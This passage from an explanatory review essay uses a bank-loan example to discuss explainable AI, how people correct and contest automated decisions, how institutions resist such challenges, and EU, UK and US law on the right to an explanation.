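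Order therefore seems to be a minor problem, at least for a task that needs no expertise. The difficulty of the photo mattered far more. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face on easy photos but only 62% on difficult ones. A model that learned from their boxes would get its worst guidance on the difficult photos, where it probably needed the most help. The experiments had no model to retrain, so they can't show how much harm this would do.

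### Does correcting a system make people trust it less?

In 2020, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan reported that people who corrected a face detector trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The researchers suspected that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

The results are less clear in their newer paper, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). It describes three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first, 107 people reviewed detected faces. Some only said whether each result was correct, while others also redrew the boxes. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In the detailed results, though, trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the difference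 in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance. The only significant difference was that people who redrew boxes thought the system had got worse over time. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that had most influenced its choice. Letting some participants change these words had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed because of the kind of feedback. A face is either in the box or not, so redrawing the box fixes an obvious error, whereas choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like shaping the system. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and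 they acknowledge that no experiment varied only how subjective the feedback was.

A more troubling result is that participants in both text experiments thought the program had become more accurate, although it hadn't changed. Even people who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect an update thought so. A user's impression that a correction has worked is therefore weak evidence that it has.

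Explanations can strengthen such impressions. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions in which an AI system made the same predictions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations gradually came to match the rule, and fell to 12% when they didn't. Judging a model by its explanations is sensible if they reflect what it relies on. But constraining a model's explanations can make them match the rule while the model goes on using a shortcut. People who judged such a model as the students did would trust it too much.

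### When the explanation is the program

A correction changes a system more directly when the explanation is part of what the system runs. In EluciDebug, lowering a word's importance changes the number the classifier uses. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a whole program.

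In one system, the user puts on a mixed-reality headset and acts out a soccer tactic while explaining it aloud. An AI model that handles images and text turns the recording into a program. The system displays the program as a flow chart of actions and conditions, such as "wait until you have the ball", so users never have to read code. A virtual player also acts out the program with a spoken commentary. If the player runs towards the goal when it should pass, the user marks that step and says what is wrong, and the AI model rewrites the program.

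Twenty experienced players taught the system and could correct it at most twice. Each player also drew the intended flow chart, and the researchers measured *completeness* as the share of its boxes and arrows that also appeared in the system's version. After corrections, completeness rose by an average of 16.7 percentage points among the 12 players in that comparison. Players' scores for how well the virtual player carried out the tactic rose by 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

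Neither measure improved for seven of the 20. Some programs stopped because they were waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system didn't tell users which condition it was. Some users wanted the player to run in a curve, which the program had no command for. In other cases the AI model misread the correction. One user ended with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model took this as an instruction and cut the program short.

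So a model still has to interpret the correction, and it can get it wrong. But people can inspect the result. The flow chart comes from the code that the virtual player follows, so if a condition on the chart changes, the condition in the program has changed too. When a neural network is trained with a penalty, a change in its explanation doesn't guarantee a matching change in the network. However, the flow chart method only works for behaviour that people can write down as a manageable set of steps. A quarter of the players found even these charts hard to follow as they grew, and nobody knows how to write a readable program that recognises horses.

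Ana's bank uses a one-line formula, which already serves as an explanation that people can edit. An analyst could therefore easily change the formula when the mistake is in Ana's file. If the analyst took Ana's complaint to mean that missed payments are irrelevant and deleted them from the formula, she would score 55 and get the loan. But an applicant with the same income and debts who really had missed three payments would also rise from −5 to 55 and get the loan.

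## When does an explanation help someone overturn a decision?

If the entry on Ana's file is false, the bank should reverse the refusal but keep its formula. Ana first has to show that the bank was wrong about her, and an explanation of the decision may not help her do that.

### Recourse and contestation

When the bank writes to Ana that she would have got the loan with another €1,500 a month, it offers her recourse, a way to succeed next time. She could contest the refusal on the ground that she never missed a payment, because if that is true, the bank should have approved her the first time.

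Huang and Grote point out that recourse and contestation call for different information. Recourse has to involve something the applicant can change, so it doesn't help a rejected job applicant to learn that he would have got an interview if he were three years younger. If he wants to contest the rejection, though, that may be the most valuable thing he could learn. Recourse also assumes that the applicant and the institution are cooperating, whereas someone who contests a decision is looking for a mistake that the institution may prefer not to find, since it could lead to legal liability or a loss of trust.

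### What makes a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a precise account of what someone like Ana has to establish. They compare the bank's *actual decision*, which depends on its model and the details on file, with two others:

- The *normatively correct* decision is the one the bank would make if it could see the future. It would lend to Ana if she was going to repay, and otherwise refuse.
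- The *epistemically correct* decision is the best one the bank could make from her true details. It would lend if the real probability of repayment, for people with those details, was above the bank's chosen threshold.

A bank can be right to lend to someone with an excellent record, given what it could have known, even if that person later loses their job and defaults. A decision is *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the one that the person's true details warrant.

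Both standards come from the bank's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues don't ask whether those aims are fair, and they deliberately set aside challenges based on discrimination. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiating out of court, and a bank committed to its own standards should reverse a decision that breaks them.

### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a mistake

Many researchers have assumed that explanations help people contest decisions by exposing absurdities. Freiesleben and colleagues found a good example in a German credit dataset. A model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, even though asking for slightly more money shouldn't make someone a better risk.

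If the two applications deserve the same decision, the model got one of them wrong. The error may be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right.

The paper proves the point with an artificial model with a single input, *x*, between 0 and 1. An applicant's true chance of repaying equals *x*, and the bank wants to lend when it is above 50%. The model estimates this chance as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant with *x* = 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and is rightly refused, since the true chance is 20%. From a counterfactual explanation, this applicant could learn that the model would have approved someone at 0.26, where its estimate is 52%. The explanation exposes an error, since someone at 0.26 has only a 26% chance of repaying and should be refused, but correcting that error wouldn't help the applicant at 0.20.

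LIME gives even weaker grounds for overturning a decision. At *x* = 0.60, a LIME explanation would show that a higher *x* lowers the model's estimate, although a higher *x* should raise it. The estimate is wrong, at 80% instead of 60%, but the model correctly approves this applicant and makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar argument about *Anchors*, a method that looks for conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision. Suppose it finds that the model refuses nearly everyone who wants a long loan and has little in their current account. An applicant might object that large savings should be enough for approval. According to the paper, this conflict again proves only that the model is wrong about someone with a similar application.

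This part of the argument is less convincing. If everyone with large savings really should get a loan, then the bank made a mistake when it refused an applicant who has them. The paper's counterexample avoids this conclusion by using a person the rule doesn't cover. But the explanation still contributes little, because the rule and the refusal establish the mistake without it.

All of these arguments depend on people's expectations being correct, and they may not be. A bank can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an almost identical 18-year-old, and a very high income can go with irregular self-employment. The proofs cover only three methods, although Freiesleben and colleagues believe that others would do no better. The proofs also don't show that explanations are useless for contesting a decision. A SHAP attribution could still direct Ana to the false entry, but she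 would need her payment records to prove it was false.

### What should be enough

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence of *an incorrect record*. Ana has to prove her true details and show that the bank's model would have approved her with them. If her payment records show no missed payment, the formula gives her 55 points, and the bank can't defend the refusal without disputing its own formula. To make this case, people need to see the data the bank holds about them and try other inputs on the model.

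The statement "With no missed payments, you would have scored 55" is also a counterfactual. Unlike the ones about income and debt, it helps Ana because it describes her as she really is.

*Overruling evidence* is relevant information that the model doesn't use. If a program flags a student's work as cheating, the student might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. A loan applicant who really did miss a payment might show that a flood had closed their business that month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more information never increases an ideal predictor's average number of mistakes and may reduce it. But a bank has no ideal predictor that can assess evidence about a flood, so the applicant has to argue that the flood makes a difference to the risk and then negotiate with the bank.

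The third kind is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose a bank trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers each starts from. If 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve, at least 30 are wrong whichever decision is correct. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

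That figure is worrying, but the refusal may still be correct, in which case the 30 models that would have approved the applicant are wrong. Predictive multiplicity therefore seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it.

Providing all this could be expensive. The bank would have to train extra models, answer people's submissions and perhaps reveal commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an institution should automate decisions at all if it can't support people who want to contest them.

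### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough information to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. The applicant who could have had the loan by asking for 38 more can't prove that the refusal was wrong, but might well persuade someone to check it.

They also consider discrimination, where a counterfactual can be much stronger evidence. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to challenge a rejection. That dispute is about how the model treats people, which a faithful counterfactual describes. Ana's dispute is about whether she made a payment, and the model's only information about that is the false entry.

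In other cases, the counterfactual is not enough. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that used personality tests. To show discrimination, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to establish that his disorder lowered his result and that it had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have such evidence.

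In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual shows that this is because he is vegan. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Huang and Grote suggest that he could use this to argue that the model's reasoning doesn't apply to him. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction may be right even though the reason is wrong, and he has a good case for having it reviewed but not for having it reversed.

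Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual chosen by the institution is unlikely to be enough, since the institution could pick one that suits its interests. Checking every possibility on people's behalf is also hard, because a decision may change only when several characteristics change together. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

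Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. Without a limit, someone could reconstruct the model or work out private information about others. Since people may not know which questions to ask, case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge would help them. A case worker who knew Behm's history might suggest asking about the personality test. Huang and Grote claim only that such support would make counterfactuals more suitable for contesting decisions, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

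The remaining disagreement is therefore fairly small. Both papers argue that people should be able to question the model with inputs they choose, and both reject the idea that giving someone a counterfactual is enough for them to contest a decision.

### Weighing an objection

Once Ana objects, somebody has to weigh her objection against the bank's reasons. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) describes how a program could do this. The person and the machine each have a private map of claims that attack or support one another and lead to the claim in dispute. Each party gives every claim in its map a starting weight between 0 and 1, based on how convincing it finds that claim before considering the others.

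The two participants take turns adding attacks and supports to a shared map. Each must add the other's contributions to its own map, but decides for itself how much weight to give a new claim. It then recalculates the strength of the disputed claim. A participant is in favour of the claim if that strength is above 0.5 and against it if the strength is below 0.5. The dispute is resolved when both are on the same side.

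Several scoring rules would work. The one that Rago and colleagues use in their examples, called DF-QuAD, starts from a claim's weight *v*, the combined strength of its attackers *A*, and the combined strength of its supporters *S*:

- If A is at least as large as S, strength = v − v × (A − S)
- If S is larger, strength = v + (1 − v) × (S − A)

Two attackers with strengths *p* and *q* have a combined strength of p + q − p × q, and so do two supporters. Here is an invented map for the bank's program:

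| Claim | Role | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| The bank should lend to Ana | Disputed claim | 0.6 |
| She missed a payment | Attacks the disputed claim | 0.7 |
| Her income covers the repayments | Supports the disputed claim | 0.3 |

The disputed claim has a strength of 0.6 − 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36, so the program recommends against lending. Ana then adds that her bank statement shows the payment, which attacks the claim that she missed it. If the program gives her argument a weight of 0.8, the strength of the missed-payment claim falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14. The support is now stronger than the attack, so the strength of the disputed claim rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.14) = 0.664 and the program recommends lending.

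If the program gives her bank statement a weight of 0.2, the missed payment keeps a strength of 0.56 and the disputed claim reaches only 0.444, so the program's decision stays the same. The rule determines how the weights combine, but someone still has to check whether the statement is genuine to choose a sensible weight.

Rago and colleagues tested the approach in simulations, with no human participants. They generated random maps for a simulated machine and a simulated human who disagreed, and ran 1,000 disputes for each set-up. In the results below, the simulated human gave the machine's claims somewhat less weight than it otherwise would have, to imitate confirmation bias:

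| Machine's behaviour | Weight given to the human's claims | Disputes resolved | Of these, resolved in the machine's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up to four arguments at once and gets no reply | None received | 8.6% | 100% |
| Takes turns, using its strongest argument | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Takes turns, using its strongest argument | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Takes turns, using its strongest argument | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
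| Takes turns, using the argument it expects to have most effect | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

In simulations, exchanging arguments resolved more disputes than a one-way explanation did, especially when the machine could learn from the human. The improvement came largely from the machine changing its position, but the arguments were random and neither side was right, so the simulations can't show whether it should have changed. A machine that gives full weight to every argument it receives would resolve many disputes, but it would also accept unfounded objections.

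The last row reflects the finding that the strongest argument isn't always the most persuasive. In one of the paper's worked examples, a human argument of strength 0.6 raised the machine's score from 0.336 to only 0.42. An argument of strength 0.5 raised it to 0.546 and changed the machine's position, because it supported a claim that the machine had underrated.

The method also needs a map that accurately represents the model's reasoning, and Rago and colleagues assume that one is available. A map of the bank's formula would be fairly easy to draw, but a map of a large neural network could be very hard. Freiesleben and colleagues criticise an earlier argument-based tool, Algocate, on similar grounds, because someone must specify all the relevant norms in logical form and rank the strength of arguments.

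### What people want when they contest a decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers. They showed each person an invented letter in which their city warned that it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental and mentioned a fine of up to €21,750. The person could object by telephone within six weeks. The letter said the city used an AI system, which the researchers modelled on one that Amsterdam had designed but had not put into use as of January 2024.

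Participants also received an information sheet with a SHAP-style explanation. The street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) contributed most to the risk score, followed by details such as floor area and number of rooms. Participants couldn't dispute the street code if they lived on that street. They were dissatisfied because the sheet only gave reasons for suspecting them, and they wanted to know which rule they had broken and what the evidence was. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said.

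All the participants wanted to know why the city had flagged them, so that they could work out what kind of dispute they were in. If they had broken the rules, they would accept the warning. If they had rented out the home with a licence, they could produce the licence. If they had never rented it out, they would have to prove that they hadn't. Some participants began to question the AI system itself, but only in this last situation.

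People who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. Those who knew more asked about the data and possible bias. Only people with experience of AI fairness wanted to examine the model and its development. A longer technical explanation would therefore give many people nothing they could use in an objection.

Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen to them and could handle unusual cases. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions on their behalf and compare similar cases. They thought people could challenge the system itself more effectively as a group, since one person can't easily tell whether an error is part of a pattern.

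They also resented having to correct the system's mistakes. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose, and one thought employees should contest the AI's output themselves before sending a letter. Another suggested that the city contact people to discuss the case before issuing any warning.

The participants were reacting to a hypothetical letter, and people who receive a real one might behave differently. A few said they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview. All the participants had university degrees, so people with less education may need even more help than this group asked for.

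### How institutions respond

A good argument is of limited use if the institution won't engage with it. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 real disputes over AI systems, which they found through an incident database, earlier research and news reports. They identified six ways in which institutions resist:

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada claimed that a chatbot that had misinformed a customer was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". |
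| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials emphasised that some people got more hours of home care under an algorithm that substantially cut the hours of nearly half. |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York. |
| Defending the algorithm | After a false facial-recognition match led to a wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work". |
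| Keeping the system secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting people's Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. |
| Conceding little or late | Amazon appealed against a fine and continued the disputed practice in the meantime. |

Some of these responses may be justified. For example, Pi and colleagues acknowledge that human operators are sometimes to blame. Their cases come from public sources, so we can't use them to estimate how common each tactic is or how often institutions quietly correct a mistake after a telephone call.

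The Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong* shows how people can contest a decision even when they can't get an explanation. The state kept secret the formula it had used to cut the plaintiffs' support, so they couldn't examine it. They argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, which made the missing explanation part of their case. In 2017, they secured a legal requirement that the state replace the system. By 2026, about fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho still hadn't fully replaced it.

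Other disputes ended much faster. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades in 2020, and a South Korean company shut down its chatbot Lee-Luda. Pi and colleagues attribute quick results like these to a combination of immediate harm, a clearly responsible institution, public pressure and an easy alternative. The British government, for instance, could use teachers' assessments instead. A strong case isn't enough on its own. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

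Pi and colleagues divide the outcomes into four levels. *Individual* outcomes include compensation and corrected decisions, *system-level* outcomes include repairing or withdrawing the AI system, and *structural* outcomes include new laws and policies. The fourth level covers disputes that produced little or no change. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the lawsuits over harm to teenagers had ended, while the families were still waiting for a remedy.

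An institution can also correct individual cases without fixing the system behind them. Arkansas made adjustments for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to its algorithm, which it eventually abandoned after lawsuits and public protest. Ana's bank could do something similar. Her harm is concrete, the bank is clearly responsible for the refusal, and correcting one file takes little work, so she has a good chance of getting her loan. But if another lender caused the error by misreporting a batch of payments, correcting only Ana's file would leave every other applicant in that batch with a false entry to discover and contest.

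## What explanation does the law guarantee?

Ana's bank might correct her file voluntarily, but people in the EU also have rights they can enforce. The main ones come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. That phrase could require anything from a sentence of reasons to the full source code. The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled much of what the phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

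### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to a court in Vienna, this information made her credit look very good, so it couldn't explain the refusal.

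Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company objected that it had a trade secret to protect, and lost in a federal court in 2019. It still disclosed nothing further, and the city authorities, who had the job of enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the company owed her. That court consulted an expert, who thought she should get:

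- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation

The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. It also asked whether the information must be good enough for CK to contest the decision, and what happens when a company claims a trade secret.

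### What the explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a result. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. The explanation must therefore be concise, easy to find and in plain language, and it must show people which of their data the company used. A company can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated.

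A company can't meet its duty by sending CK a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judgment doesn't forbid companies to disclose a formula, but they have to explain it.

The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of some other calculation isn't enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the favourable one it described to CK, the company must explain how it reached the real one and why the two differ. CK may still find it hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful, because the Court didn't adopt the expert's proposal to give her other scores for comparison.

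The judgment also mentions a method that resembles counterfactual explanation. The Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. National courts may accept such an explanation, but companies have no general duty to provide one. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise presents it as something that "could" be appropriate.

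Article 15 also gives people access to the data themselves, and the Court of Justice of the EU held that this is the right to use for finding errors. People can then have false data corrected under Article 16. Ana would need both rights, because even a perfect explanation of the formula wouldn't tell her where the missed payment came from. If an organisation got someone's data from elsewhere, Article 15 requires it to disclose any information it has about the source.

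### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

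This prevents a company from deciding alone what to keep secret, as Idaho tried to do with its Medicaid formula. But it doesn't guarantee that the person will see everything. In some cases, the authority or court may be the only outsider who can compare the explanation with the real calculation.

### Which decisions count

The right to an explanation of the logic is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can generally make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives people at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards.

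The word "solely" could have left a large gap. A credit agency might argue that it only calculates scores, while the bank or phone operator makes the decisions. The agency would then owe no explanation, and the company that decides might have to explain a score it didn't calculate. The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. This is why Dun & Bradstreet could owe CK an explanation even though it was the phone operator that refused her.

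In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. The proposal would also let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, seems to want to change less. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), still included a passage on when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times reported that negotiations would start only after the Parliament had agreed its own position. The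 proposal was not yet law, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 may not cover the many important decisions that a person genuinely makes with the help of software. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is meant to cover them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

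The request goes to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, not to the company that developed it. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

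Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, but it is hard to establish whether people can use it yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which moved many of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case. It postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and doesn't change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

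Other parts of the Act make it doubtful that anyone can rely on this right before December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that its system doesn't count as high-risk yet. Article 111(2), which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* also amended, is a stronger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every credit-scoring system in use today falls into this group. Read literally, the exemption also covers Article 86, and it could protect an unchanged system long after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

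The exemption refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers, the organisations that use these systems. The literal reading, that the exemption also covers Article 86, therefore seems stronger until a court decides otherwise. Against that reading, the amendment's introduction describes the exemption mainly as extra time for the companies that supply the systems, whereas Article 86 concerns deployers. The legislators also could have postponed Article 86 explicitly, but they didn't.

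Deployers may also lack the information they need to answer. A guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, explains that developers are meant to supply it in the instructions for use. That duty is in Section 2 of Chapter III, so it doesn't apply until December 2027 either.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Companies can now automate significant decisions in most situations, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still give people information about the decision, let them give their views and contest it, and provide human intervention. British courts can take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account, but it doesn't bind them.

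US federal law is narrower and more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can request them. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. "Late payments" could be enough for Ana, even if the lender doesn't mention the 35 points or the threshold of 50.

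If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a way to correct mistakes. The lender must identify the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can dispute the report. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or can't verify. Neither law gives the applicant a general right to have a person at the lender review the refusal. The dispute process could still work well for someone in Ana's position, because it deals directly with the false record.

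### One statement or an exchange?

A single adequate statement can satisfy the right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU set standards for what a company must tell people and how clearly, but it didn't require the company to answer follow-up questions or check whether they had understood. If Ana received a good letter and then asked what would happen with a debt ratio of 20%, the judgment wouldn't clearly oblige the bank to work it out. Article 86 also requires only an explanation. A bank could comply with both without any of the monitoring or scaffolding that co-construction depends on.

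People who get an inadequate statement can demand a better one, but they may have to go to an authority or a court. CK was still trying to get her explanation more than five years after the federal court ruled in her favour.

A company can't meet the right to contest with a letter alone, because someone has to receive the person's objection and consider it. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities add that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, which the bank workers interviewed by Lee and colleagues often seemed to lack. The legal minimum is therefore a short exchange consisting of an explanation, an objection and a human review. Article 22(3) doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, or require the reviewer to discuss the case with the person.

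### What Ana can demand

Suppose Ana lives in the EU and the bank's software refuses her without any real human involvement. She asks for an explanation, and the bank considers four possible replies:

| The bank's reply | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | No. It doesn't identify any of the data that the bank used. |
| The scoring formula, with no further comment | Probably not. It is simpler than the formulas the Court had in mind, but it doesn't show which figures the bank entered for Ana. |
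| "You would have got the loan with an income of €3,900 or a debt ratio of 11.25%." | Probably not. Both statements are true, but Ana can't tell that the bank also used a missed payment. |
| "We used your income of €2,400, your debt ratio of 30% and one missed payment. You scored 35 and needed 50. With no missed payments, you would have scored 55." | Probably. It identifies the data, describes how they led to the refusal and shows what would have changed it. |

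These are predictions, since a national court would have to apply the judgment to the facts. The third reply matters most, because a bank might read the Court's remark about different data as permission to send any counterfactual it likes. That reading is hard to defend, because the company must show people which data it used.

The fourth reply is a single letter that shows Ana what to dispute. She can then ask where the entry came from, have it corrected if it is false, and contest the refusal with someone who can change it. The GDPR normally gives the bank one month to respond to such requests.

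Ana's position is less clear if a loan officer considers the score but actually makes the decision. She can still see and correct her data, but Article 22 may not apply, and Article 86 probably won't help her yet. Article 86 might never cover this bank, because the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and the bank's formula may be that kind of software.

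A more specific law, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, could fill the gap. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can request an explanation, express her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The processing doesn't have to be fully automated, so the loan officer's involvement wouldn't remove these rights.

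If Ana's payment records show that the entry is false, the bank must correct it and a person must reconsider the refusal, but none of these laws entitles her to the loan.

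## Who should be told what?

Ana isn't the only person who needs an explanation of her refusal. The loan officer has to discuss it with her, an auditor may want to check it, and a regulator may ask whether the bank treats applicants lawfully. Herrera, García and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Explainers*, argue that these people should get different explanations. They call an explanation *role-sensitive* if its content, its form and what the recipient can do next all depend on the recipient's institutional role. Applied to Ana's refusal, their proposal might look like this:

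| Recipient | Content | Form | What they can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her income, debt ratio and missed payment, her score of 35, and the 55 she would have had without the missed payment | Short letter in plain language, with a way to ask questions | Dispute the entry and ask for a human review |
| Loan officer | The same facts, the source of the entry, and what the formula ignores | Screen to use while talking to Ana | Add documents or context, and send the case to someone who can reverse the refusal |
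| Auditor | Inputs, scores and objections for many applicants, and the version of the formula behind each score | Searchable log | Run the formula again, compare cases and report faults |
| Regulator | How the bank meets each legal duty, and when it changed the formula | Report with supporting records | Demand more evidence or order changes |

If another lender misreported a batch of payments, Ana could find only the error in her own file. An auditor could find the others by searching the log for missed payments that the same lender reported on the same day. But Ana knows she paid on time, and the auditor can't learn that from the log.

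### Duties and decision rights

A role includes duties and *decision rights*, the decisions a person has the authority to make. Expertise is separate from role. If Ana were a credit analyst at another bank, she might understand the formula better than the loan officer, and her letter wouldn't need to define a debt-to-income ratio. But she still couldn't open other applicants' files or reverse the refusal, and she would still have the right to contest it.

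Researchers sometimes classify recipients by both role and knowledge. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort them into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. They also rate each group's knowledge, giving subjects a "low" for both technical knowledge and knowledge of the field. That is a sensible first guess about a bank's customers, but it is wrong about Ana the credit analyst. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that one person can have several roles, as when a developer audits a model.

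Expertise also varies within a role. Lee and colleagues interviewed six doctors who used AI systems but made the final decisions themselves. The experienced ones wanted brief signals to compare with their own judgement, while less experienced doctors needed fuller reasons to learn from. One radiologist designed a separate explanation for each group. The doctors had the same duties, so explanations based only on their role would have suited some of them badly.

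### LoBOX

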